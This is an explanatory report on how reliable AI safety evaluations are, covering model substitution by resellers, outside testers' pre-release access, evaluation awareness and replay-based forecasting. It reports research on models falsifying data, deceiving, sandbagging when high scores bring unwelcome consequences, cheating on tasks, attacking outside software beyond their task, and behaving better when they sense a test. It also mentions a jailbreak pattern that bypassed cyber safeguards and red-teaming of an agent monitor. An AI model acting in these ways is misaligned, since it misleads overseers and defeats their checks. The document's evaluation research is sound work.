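The highest rates of apparent substitution come from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", which sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without disclosing how they obtain it. Researchers had used them in 187 academic papers, often in places where the official services aren't available. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three popular services. Of these 24 endpoints, 11 failed a check of the model's identity, and three more differed substantially from the official version.

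Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of questions correctly on a medical benchmark through Google's own API, but only about 37% through the shadow APIs. On safety tests, some services' answers were less harmful than the official API's, while others had nearly twice the official harmfulness score. A safety researcher who used one of these services could have published a finding about the wrong model.

Zhang and colleagues caution that a drop in accuracy shows only that a reseller's service differs from the official one, and that an unstable connection could cause the drop. If the answers also match the fingerprint of another known model, that suggests substitution but doesn't prove it. Neither result shows that anyone meant to deceive. The researchers don't extend their findings to the other 14 services.

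A reseller or host promises to deliver someone else's model, so evaluators can compare what it serves with an independent standard. A developer that serves its own closed model decides what the model's name refers to. If it retrains the model and keeps the name, the same statistical test will detect a change, but customers may have agreed to receive updates. Keeping the name becomes deceptive if the developer claims that the model has not changed, or lets people believe that an old evaluation covers the new version. Some model names include a date, such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-20261017, which makes it easier to identify the version tested.

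A provider may also reroute requests to a different variant when its computers are busy. Cai and colleagues accept that this can be well meant, but it invalidates a benchmark if the provider doesn't disclose it.

Evaluators can use Gao and colleagues' method to check a closed model for unannounced updates by comparing this month's answers with last month's. An outside evaluator could also use it to compare the endpoint a developer gave her with an ordinary account she bought herself. She would need the same settings and system prompt on both, and she could run the comparison only once the model was on sale. A match would not rule out rare substitution of a different model.

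### The API and the app

All of these tests compare APIs with one another or with downloaded weights, but many people use AI through an app such as ChatGPT or Gemini. The developer may add instructions, web search and filters to the app, so its answers can differ from the API's even when both run the same weights.

The evidence on how a developer's instructions affect evaluations is indirect. *AgentProv* (2026) found that when an honest provider added its own system prompt, tests based on the model's text wrongly indicated that the provider was serving a different model. It therefore identifies models by which tools they use in set situations. The study covered API providers, not apps, but a developer's instructions in its own app should change the text in the same way. If such instructions can make a model look like a different one, an evaluator should not assume that her API results apply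 to the app.

In an invented example, an evaluator sends 100 dangerous requests to a model through its API, and the model answers 20. In the app, instructions to be cautious reduce this to 12. Web search finds missing details that let the model answer 5 more, making 17. A filter then blocks 10 of these answers before the user sees them. The share of requests that get an answer is therefore 20% in the API test and 7% in the app.

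She might conclude from the 20% and the 7% alone that the app's instructions made the model much safer, when the filter caused most of the drop. To find out, she would have to add the instructions, search and filter one at a time and retest after each. Usually only the developer can do this, because outsiders can't switch off the filter and may not know the instructions. The API result may still describe the risk well for businesses that build on the API without these protections. On other measures, the app could do worse than the API. Search might make the app more accurate on recent events, for instance, but also expose it to malicious web pages that an API test would miss.

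### Two cases from Facebook

Researchers who study social media had similar problems with Facebook. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved a random subset of consenting users from Facebook's usual feed to one that showed the newest posts first. Guess and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that people with the newest-first feed saw more content from untrustworthy sources. Readers could easily conclude that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation.

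But Meta had made emergency changes to the algorithm around the election to limit misinformation. In 2024, Bagchi and colleagues argued in the same journal that these changes had reduced the misinformation seen by the comparison group, which still had the usual feed. Meta had publicly announced temporary restrictions on likely election misinformation two days after the vote. Random assignment made the comparison fair for those months, but it could not show how the algorithm behaved after the emergency measures ended. This is similar to the problem with visiting villages in the dry season, except that Meta could change the conditions as well as the date.

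The second case is Social Science One, a partnership set up in 2018 that gave academics data on the links that Facebook users saw and shared. In 2021, Facebook admitted that the data left out about half of its US users, those whose activity gave too little sign of their political views. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, had noticed that the figures did not match a report Facebook had published. Facebook apologised and called the omission a technical error. A study that used these data to examine links to false information would still be biased if politically active users see more or fewer such links than other users do.

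Giglietto found the error because he could compare the data with a second source. Maverick's users had the downloaded weights, and Zhang and colleagues had the official APIs. Safety evaluators often have no second source, especially when they test a pre-release checkpoint that customers never receive, so they could easily miss a difference. The known cases show that the version an outsider examines can differ from the one people use, by design or by accident, but they don't show how often this happens in safety evaluations. The 11 failures out of 31 came from companies hosting Meta's models, and the 11 out of 24 came from unofficial resellers, so neither figure is a good estimate for a developer that gives an evaluator access to its own model.

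## Records of access: what outside testers receive before a model is released

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had three days with GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in September 2026. On two of those days, Apollo could read the model's reasoning, the text it writes before answering. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the test was short and Astra often wrote that it was probably being tested, Apollo concluded that the low rate was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment (whether it reliably pursues the goals its developer intended).

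These details come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. System cards and evaluators' own reports rarely let a reader check that the tested version matched the released one, but they do record some of the test conditions. Those conditions often suggest which way the result is likely to be wrong.

### Seven evaluations before release

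miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected published access times, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking the results. The table below combines that collection with the Astra system card, METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, Sato's account of the GPT-5 redactions, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a guide that discusses several recent tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body, and SecureBio tests models on biology and biosecurity. A dash marks a condition missing from these accounts.

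| Evaluation | Version tested and stated differences from release | Time | Safeguards | Reasoning visible? | Who chose the questions? | Developer's review of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-5 (2025) | First checkpoint arrived four weeks before release | 3 weeks | — | Yes | METR | Yes, with some details removed |
| Apollo, Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | Two checkpoints, 12 and 10 days before release | Under 12 days | — | — | Apollo | Apollo gave no formal assessment |
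| SecureBio, GPT-5.5 (2026) | Two pre-release checkpoints | 8 days | — | — | SecureBio | — |
| UK AISI, GPT-5.5 cyber safeguards (2026) | — | — | On | — | OpenAI supplied the harmful requests | — |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | Final checkpoint, and a version with fewer restrictions | — | Normal and reduced | Yes | METR | OpenAI's approval required |
| Apollo, GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Near-final, described as representative | 3 days | — | On 2 days | Apollo | — |
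| UK AISI, GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Other AI models simulated its tools in one test | "Limited" | — | Yes | UK AISI | — |

The European Union's code of practice for makers of general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Most of the recent access periods that miclchen lists are shorter. METR had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, while UK AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. METR came closest with GPT-5, receiving its first checkpoint 20 business days before the release. But miclchen could not establish whether METR kept its access until the release, and METR's work took three weeks.

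### How each condition shifts the result

A model usually becomes more capable during training, so tests of an early checkpoint tend to understate what the released model can do. Differences in behaviour are harder to predict. If the developer is still training the model to refuse harmful requests, an early checkpoint will comply with some requests that the released model refuses.

Giving evaluators more time can make this problem worse. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a model may change so much in the 20 business days before release that evaluators describe a version nobody will use. They could avoid this by doing the slow work on an early checkpoint and repeating the main tests on the final one, if the developer leaves them a few days for it.

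Short tests usually understate a model's capability because evaluators need time to build software that helps it perform at its best and to let it work for long enough. In a UK AISI test of simulated cyberattacks, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and it was still rising at the highest limit.

But a rushed test can also make a model look too capable. OpenAI cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, which at first suggested a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the model's successes and found that some involved cheating. An evaluator without time for that review would have published the higher figure.

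OpenAI's own virology test of Astra gives an idea of how much refusals can lower a capability score. Astra got 56% of 322 questions right, or 63% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. OpenAI uses the higher figure as a cautious upper limit. Astra would presumably have got some of the refused questions wrong, so its real ability probably lies between the two scores.

A model variant with its safeguards turned off overstates what ordinary users can obtain, but it may be a better guide to what skilled attackers can obtain. UK AISI's experts found a single attack pattern that made GPT-5.5 produce forbidden material across the harmful cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. This shows that the safeguards could be bypassed, even though OpenAI chose the requests. Failed attacks on the same requests would have been much weaker evidence that the safeguards work.

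Seeing a model's reasoning helps an evaluator correct both overestimates and underestimates of its ability. When METR had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning, the review exposed many cases of cheating, which would have made the model look too capable. It also helped METR decide that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. Partial access limits such checks. Apollo could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare how often Astra and an older model, GPT-5.5, mentioned being tested.

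The product around a model can affect test results as much as the model itself. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces where they could make unauthorised purchases or leak data. It tested each model on its own and then with the instructions that users get by default, which tell the model when to stop and ask for approval. GPT-5.6 Sol caused a harmful outcome in 18.8% of tests without the instructions and 8.0% with them. For Astra, the rates were 3.4% and 3.0%. An evaluator who had only the bare models would have estimated Sol's rate at more than twice what it was with the instructions, but would have got Astra's about right. She would have concluded that Sol caused harm between five and six times as often as Astra, when with the instructions it did so less than three times as often.

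Restricted access can therefore make a developer look worse as well as better. UK AISI's test of Astra may be another example. It gave the model hard cybersecurity exercises in a simulated network where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went beyond its task and attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the network might be fake, and UK AISI does not yet know how much this affected its choices. If Astra attacks only targets it correctly identifies as fake, the test overstates the danger. The same suspicion could have made Astra behave better than usual in Apollo's test, which would make Apollo's result too favorable.

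### Levels of access and the EU Code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, commits the companies that sign it to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not define the term precisely. A company can meet the standard through "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels (AL1 to AL3) and matched each to one of these phrases.

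| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Phrase in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Queries before release, checkpoints, variants without safety training, visible reasoning, filters that the evaluator can switch off | System prompt, dangerous topics in the training data, how the safeguards work, statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
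| AL2, "grey-box" | Adds further training on the evaluator's own data, the probabilities of possible outputs, and the filters' responses | Adds settings for tools and outputs, and the methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | "The state of the art" |
| AL3, "white-box" | Adds the model's internal workings and full access to the filters | Adds the contents of the training data, and complete internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

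The additions at AL2 help with rare events. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 200 times has an 82% chance of never seeing it. If she knows what the answer would look like and has the output probabilities, she can calculate its probability without waiting for it to appear. If she can also train the model further, she can try to remove its refusals, as an attacker with the same access might.

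Information about the model can matter as much as access to it. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement on GPT-5, partly because it believed that nothing relevant to the risk had changed in the model's architecture or training incentives. An evaluator can hardly learn this by asking the model questions. At a minimum, a developer can make a statement about its own tests. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI once assured METR that the company's internal results did not contradict METR's findings. Such an assurance is better than nothing, but the evaluator still cannot see how the company tested the model or how closely the two sets of results matched.

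The match with the Code is Charnock and colleagues' own reading. They admit that the Code is open to interpretation, and that following best practice may not be enough to comply with it. The label "best practice" also fits AL1 imperfectly, because the Code uses it for methods that companies already accept, and few recent evaluators seem to have had 20 business days. METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol looks fairly close to AL1 in depth, since it included the model's reasoning, a less restricted variant and answers to a questionnaire. Companies have also provided parts of AL2. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have given government testers several versions of their filters and details of known weaknesses.

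### The argument for looking inside the model

In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access, which lets an evaluator send requests and read the answers, is not enough for a rigorous audit. As Hurel and colleagues summarise the argument, an evaluator can try only a limited number of requests, and her assumptions bias which ones she tries. She may also misjudge why the model gave a bad answer, because she doesn't know how the developer designed the model. Casper and colleagues therefore wanted evaluators to see the model's internals, as well as documents about how the developer trained it.

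For example, a model might have a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. If the model sabotages code only when a request contains a particular phrase, an evaluator could send a million ordinary requests without finding out. The phrase is outside her sampling frame, and she has no way of knowing what to add.

Since 2024, some evaluators have gained access to models' raw reasoning and to model variants with fewer safeguards. Charnock and colleagues still class both as black-box access, because the evaluator sees only the model's output.

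Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that this is no longer enough, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Apollo wants evaluators to see the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs, which might reveal what the text leaves out. It also wants parity between inside and outside evaluators. If a company's own staff can suppress a model's sense of being tested, as Anthropic's have done, outside evaluators should get an equivalent tool unless the company can show they don't need it.

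Apollo carries out such evaluations, so it stands to benefit from wider access. But parity seems a reasonable request, since it covers only methods the developer has already found worth using. There is less evidence about how well outsiders could use them. Charnock and colleagues report that white-box methods have proved useful on models with downloadable weights, but that as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried them on a closed model.

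Hurel and colleagues, writing for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, found some security risk at every level of access, and the most where an evaluator can alter a model's internals. They criticise companies for deciding on access case by case, with inconsistent security rules and no common vocabulary, and suggest the AL1 to AL3 scale as a starting point. Despite the risks, they recommend that security concerns should not hinder safety-critical evaluation, though they do not say how much access is enough.

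### The developers' case

Developers have good reasons to be careful about what access they give evaluators. Someone who has a model's output probabilities can work out its size and parts of its design. An evaluator who learns how to get past a filter has information that criminals would want. One who works for several companies may unintentionally carry trade secrets between them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which unauthorised users reached its restricted Mythos Preview model through access the company had given an outside contractor. The report does not identify the contractor as an evaluator, but evaluators' accounts could create the same kind of weakness.

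Outside testing also takes staff time and can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage most of these problems. A developer can run an evaluator's analysis on its own servers so the weights never leave, show her sensitive documents in a supervised reading room, and appoint one person to handle her requests. They conclude that AL2 is "clearly within reach" today. They base this mainly on existing safeguards and practice in other industries, so it is unclear how much of a burden AL2 would be for an AI company a few weeks before a launch.

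OpenAI argued in its May 2026 guide that even generous access produces misleading results if the test is badly designed. An evaluator should first decide what she wants to claim. To find out the most a model can do, she needs the tools and budget that a capable user would choose. To compare two models, she should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To show that safeguards work, she needs the strongest attack a realistic opponent could make.

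In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.5 did better on long simulated cyberattacks when its harness condensed earlier work while keeping the important parts. An evaluator whose harness lacked this feature would have underestimated the model. OpenAI now advises evaluators on getting the best performance from its models and asks them to run at least a baseline test in Codex, its own coding tool.

This advice would usually raise estimates of what a model can do, so it is hard to see as an attempt to make the models look harmless. But it leaves the evaluator relying on the developer to explain how its model works best, with little way of knowing whether OpenAI's own staff get better results with methods they haven't shared.

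OpenAI explicitly leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, so the guide does not answer Apollo's argument. To measure whether a model *can* carry out a cyberattack, a good harness and a large budget may well matter more than access to its internals. Apollo's case is stronger for tests of whether a model *would* deceive people, since a deceptive model might behave well only while someone is watching.

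### Which models, evaluators and results become public

A developer also decides whether outsiders can test a model at all before release. Hurel and colleagues cite research that found large differences between companies, some of which gave outsiders almost no access to unreleased models. These companies contribute few evaluations to the public record, so the record may make access look more generous than it is across the industry.

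However, a company's absence from the record doesn't prove that it refused access, because miclchen includes only evaluations with a published or approximate duration. The collection has one Google model, from 2024, and none from xAI, although METR says xAI has given it access.

Developers also choose which outsiders get access. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that AI companies have treated governments, independent evaluators and cybersecurity researchers differently. A company could therefore truthfully say that outsiders had early access to its model even if independent evaluators had none.

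Short deadlines also affect which evaluators can contribute. Apollo received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, 12 days before the launch. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time to develop. Anthropic disclosed this in its system card, so readers know that an assessment is missing. Evaluators can run a ready-made set of questions in a week but often can't invent a new experiment that quickly, so published results will tend to cover the dangers that people already know how to test for.

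Developers can also put a model to new uses after the tests end. Twenty-six days after releasing Astra, on September 29, OpenAI added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, to the model's system card. Apollo's three days with a near-final version of the model provide little evidence of how it behaves as a continuously running agent.

Developers often publish test results without details that readers need to interpret them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports on chemistry and biology tests against STREAM, a list of reporting criteria. OpenAI's report on its o3 model fully or partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The best result on any test was 5 of 19 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro report and 11 of 23 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report.

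OpenAI's guide recommends that evaluation reports describe the model, its tools and safeguards, and the budget for the test. Following this recommendation would fill most of the gaps in the safeguards column above. But the guide does not recommend reporting when the evaluator received the model or whether the developer could block the report's text. METR does disclose that its reports are subject to OpenAI's approval.

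## Behaviour under test and in use: how well do results carry over?

OpenAI tests its models on difficult requests that earlier models handled badly. GPT-5.2 produced harassing content in 19% of these tests, but in about 0.06% of its replies in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Both figures come from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff. The test requests are a sample of situations that OpenAI chose for being hard, and that choice was enough to produce the gap without anyone altering the model or hiding anything.

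Such tests can also give the wrong idea of whether models are getting better or worse. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the rate at which the model helped with violent wrongdoing rose slightly on the difficult requests, from 2.1% to 2.9%, but fell in use, from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 replies.

A second problem is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is probably being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work. For every kind of test, it labelled at least 98.9% of the records as tests, compared with 5.4% of records from real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. If a model behaves differently when it notices such clues, its test results will be misleading even if an honest developer supplies the released model.

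### The UK study of Opus 4.5 Preview

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether AI models would sabotage safety research. The models were Opus 4.5 Preview, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and three released models. The instructions described each model as a research assistant inside an AI company. Its tasks included writing training data and choosing a monitor for another model. Some tasks gave it a possible motive for doing bad work, such as helping to make its own successor less inclined to preserve itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the human user and simulated the software tools' responses.

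The researchers found no confirmed sabotage. An AI grader flagged some runs, but people reviewed a subset of these and judged them all false alarms. Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 often openly refused the work.

Opus 4.5 Preview mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it. The rates for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never did, but UK AISI could not read its reasoning, so this result is hard to interpret.

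Souly and colleagues examined whether models could recognise the tests when asked. They took their own institute's logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and ran summaries of the same tasks through their simulation. Each model saw one real record and one simulated record and had to identify the simulation, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Opus 4.5 Preview did best, at 62%, and most models did worse than chance. But the models could distinguish the sabotage scenarios from the institute's everyday work, often because the scenarios involved unusually sensitive, high-stakes tasks.

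Better simulation can remove signs of a test, such as an implausible tool response, but a rare task may still make the model suspicious. Souly and colleagues argue that this matters less if the same task would also make the model suspicious in real use. That seems right, but checking whether it would do so would require records of models doing sensitive research inside AI companies, which outside evaluators do not have.

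The simulation also introduced its own selection effect. Sonnet 4.5 could rewind a conversation and try another approach if the model refused or mentioned a test. The final version of each conversation therefore tends to contain fewer mentions of a test than the earlier attempts, and Souly and colleagues also report averages over all attempts.

They acknowledge that their tests might miss a model that sabotages research only when it is very confident of escaping detection. They also tried a limited set of scenarios and expect more capable models to recognise such tests more easily. The comparison data are also limited because they come from one institute's staff using one model.

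### Why a mention proves little

Souly and colleagues counted every time a model mentioned that it might be in a test, even hypothetically. Models often raised the possibility, carried on with the task, and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real. Even a model that firmly believes it is being tested may behave as it would have otherwise.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reported that the model deceived less often in runs where it mentioned a test of its alignment, which suggested that it behaved well because it had noticed the test. Apollo Research revised this conclusion in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, a later analysis with better graders. The overall correlation remained, but it came from differences between the tests. Most individual tests showed no significant relationship, and in one, GPT-5 was more likely to deceive when it mentioned the test.

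Suppose, for example, that a model takes two tests 100 times each. In the first, it mentions being tested in 40 runs and deceives in 5% of runs, whether or not it mentions being tested. In the second, it mentions being tested in 10 runs and deceives in 20%, again with or without a mention. Combining the two tests gives deception in 4 of the 50 runs with a mention (8%) and 21 of the 150 without one (14%). Awareness appears to reduce deception by almost half, although it made no difference in either test.

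A model can also recognise a test without saying so. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI results for Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests 72% of the time and disclosed awareness in 11% of interactions. An evaluator who counted only disclosures would have concluded that awareness was falling.

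Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, searched the activations of six open-weight models for unspoken awareness of being tested. They took the average difference in activations between prompts that announced a real user and prompts that announced an evaluator, then measured where other prompts fell along the direction of that difference. At each model's best layer, this measure ranked a test prompt as more test-like than an ordinary one more than 70% of the time. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and the measure barely predicted which answers did.

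The measure may partly reflect the style and subject of the prompts, not only awareness. The ordinary prompts came from real chats and the test prompts from published benchmarks, so they differed in these ways as well as in purpose.

### Changing what a model believes about a test

A better way to test whether awareness of being evaluated affects behaviour is to change that awareness while holding the task constant. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), joint work with Apollo, describes experiments in which researchers edited a model's reasoning before it acted. They measured covert actions, in which the model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to the task. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed thoughts about being evaluated and decreased when they inserted such thoughts.

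In the same project, OpenAI trained its o3 model to reason about written rules against deception before acting. The main result was that covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across a large set of tests. On conversations that resembled real ChatGPT use, deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured the two differently, so the reductions aren't directly comparable. But the training also made o3 more aware of being tested, which may explain part of the larger improvement.

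Other researchers have used steering, which adjusts a model's activations directly, to change its awareness of being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn describes an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing features linked to fake or suspicious content made Sonnet 4.5 mention tests much less and misbehave more. The abstract of *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* reports significant effects on safety behaviour in open-weight models, though these varied by model.

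The evidence is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing stated awareness of being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Steering can also change more than the belief it targets. Heidari and colleagues found that steering at some strengths made one model return empty answers. Milder steering might weaken a model's tendency to refuse without changing whether it thinks it is being tested, and *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) tries to separate the two.

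A model's beliefs about a test's purpose may matter as much as whether it notices the test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that the open-weight model Qwen3-32B complied with safety test prompts 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that they were testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that they were testing its boundaries. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look more dangerous as well as safer.

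In March 2026, OpenAI published a follow-up by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. "Metagaming" is their word for reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that is not part of the scenario. They studied a stage of o3's training that was meant to improve its abilities and included no alignment exercises. The model said it was in an alignment test in 2% of such tests at the start of this stage and 20.6% at the end. Even as it said this more often, its misbehaviour rose or stayed about as high in many of the tests.

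Later training had opposite effects in two tests. In one about falsifying logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In the other, the model learned that a high score would have an unwelcome consequence, such as the removal of some of its abilities. Metagaming in that test rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misbehaviour, meaning deliberately poor answers, rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. The fall in metagaming in the first test is ambiguous, because OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had stopped metagaming or had stopped writing it down.

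These experiments make it hard to dismiss evaluation awareness, but the size and even the direction of its effect depend on the model and the test. An evaluator who finds a 2% rate of deception in a test therefore can't use it to calculate the rate in use.

### Replaying real conversations

Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by building tests from real use. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a random user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then counted several kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same grader examined the new model's real conversations, so the researchers could compare predicted and observed rates.

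The replayed conversations looked much more like real use than ordinary tests did. GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, but in between 1.2% and 26.8% of runs in two groups of traditional alignment tests. On this and two other measures of awareness, replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones.

The table gives GPT-5.4's results per 100,000 replies for all nine kinds of misalignment that Williams and colleagues tracked. They made the forecasts by replaying conversations with GPT-5.2.

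| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating facts its reasoning indicates are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to have finished work it had not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
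| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Mentioning an evaluation in its reasoning | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

The forecast correctly predicted that false claims about tools would roughly triple. It also predicted that invented facts would fall by half, but they became more common. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The observed rate was 21 times the predicted rate.

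Williams and colleagues also forecast the rates of 11 kinds of disallowed content. For help with violent wrongdoing, the predicted and observed rates were both 15.9 per 100,000. For replies that encouraged emotional reliance on the model, the predicted rate was 10.6 and the observed rate was 32.1.

Across all 20 categories, the replay forecasts did not beat the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. They were closer in 11 categories, but their overall score was slightly worse. Replay was more useful where behaviour changed, beating that assumption in eight of the 11 categories where the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Over three releases, OpenAI had results from both replay and its difficult requests for 13 such changes. Replay gave the correct direction for 12 and the difficult requests for seven.

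Some of these predictions were made after release. OpenAI registered its first predictions on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved the method and registered new ones on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The team later corrected two errors in the comparison figures, and both corrections made replay look worse, which is some reason to trust the report.

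Most of the large errors seem to come from the replay software rather than from changes in what people asked. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, the rates still differed from those in real use. They estimate that a perfect copy of the real environment would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. Copying the environment is harder when a model edits files or uses online services, because its next step depends on what those tools return. For coding work, OpenAI had another model simulate the tools, with access to the original files and records. A GPT-5.4-based judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give.

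Replay has two limitations that better software won't remove. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. The same AI grader also produced both the predictions and the observed rates. If it always misses some kind of deception, that deception would be missing from both, and the forecast would still look accurate.

### Who can check predictions against use

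Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest evidence comes from private usage data, which only AI developers have. An outside evaluator can predict how often a model will misbehave, but usually needs the developer's records to check the prediction.

An outside evaluator can make a rougher prediction of a model's behaviour in use without recent private data. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to the release of anonymised transcripts. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models. The predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Using them to choose the better of two models gave the right answer 63.9% of the time, compared with about half the time for guessing.

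An outsider usually can't see a model's reasoning either. For the kinds of misalignment in the table, hiding this reasoning from the grader increased the average error from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

These results are encouraging for outside evaluators, but only OpenAI could have produced them, because calculating the errors required its private records. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better than other companies' models, since it consists of ChatGPT conversations. Other developers would have to run the same comparison on their own data to find out whether it works as well for their models.

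A developer that controls the records can also decide which comparisons to publish. Registering forecasts publicly, as OpenAI did, makes it harder to drop the bad ones or adjust them afterwards. But it doesn't let anyone check the observed rates, which depend on the conversations the developer includes. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, API users, temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. If people choose temporary chats for their most sensitive questions, the published rates could be wrong for those conversations.

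Privacy is a serious objection to opening these records. People tell chatbots about their health, their work and their families, and someone who lets OpenAI use her conversations to improve its models has not necessarily agreed to let outsiders read them. OpenAI automatically removed names and other identifying information before the study, but a detailed story can identify a person even without her name.

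Evaluators may not need to read the conversations, though. OpenAI published only aggregate rates and statistical comparisons, and a developer could similarly run an evaluator's grading instructions on its own servers and return the totals. This would protect users better than handing over transcripts, and the evaluator would at least decide what counts as misbehaviour. She would still have to trust the developer to apply her instructions to a fair sample.

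Evaluators can also collect records from people who consent. UK AISI did this on a small scale with its own staff's logs. Volunteers may use AI differently from other people, and WildChat's conversations are several years old. A newer public collection that included work with tools would be more useful, because nobody has yet shown that ordinary chats predict how a model behaves as an agent.

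## Case reports: evaluators working inside AI companies in 2026

Most of the records that could show how a model behaves in ordinary use stay inside the company that made it. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let a few outsiders read some of these records as embedded evaluators, who worked inside the company with some of the access an employee has. The company usually still had a say in whom they met, which records they saw, what period the records covered and which questions they could investigate.

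### One evaluator at Anthropic

In March, METR published the results of an exercise in which one evaluator attacked part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. He spent three weeks at the company, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. METR (2026) reports that he found several previously unknown weaknesses, but that none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

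METR says the idea came from an Anthropic employee, so Anthropic helped choose the question. This casts little doubt on the finding that the weaknesses existed. It matters more for the reassuring part of the result, because one person in three weeks could test only part of the monitoring.

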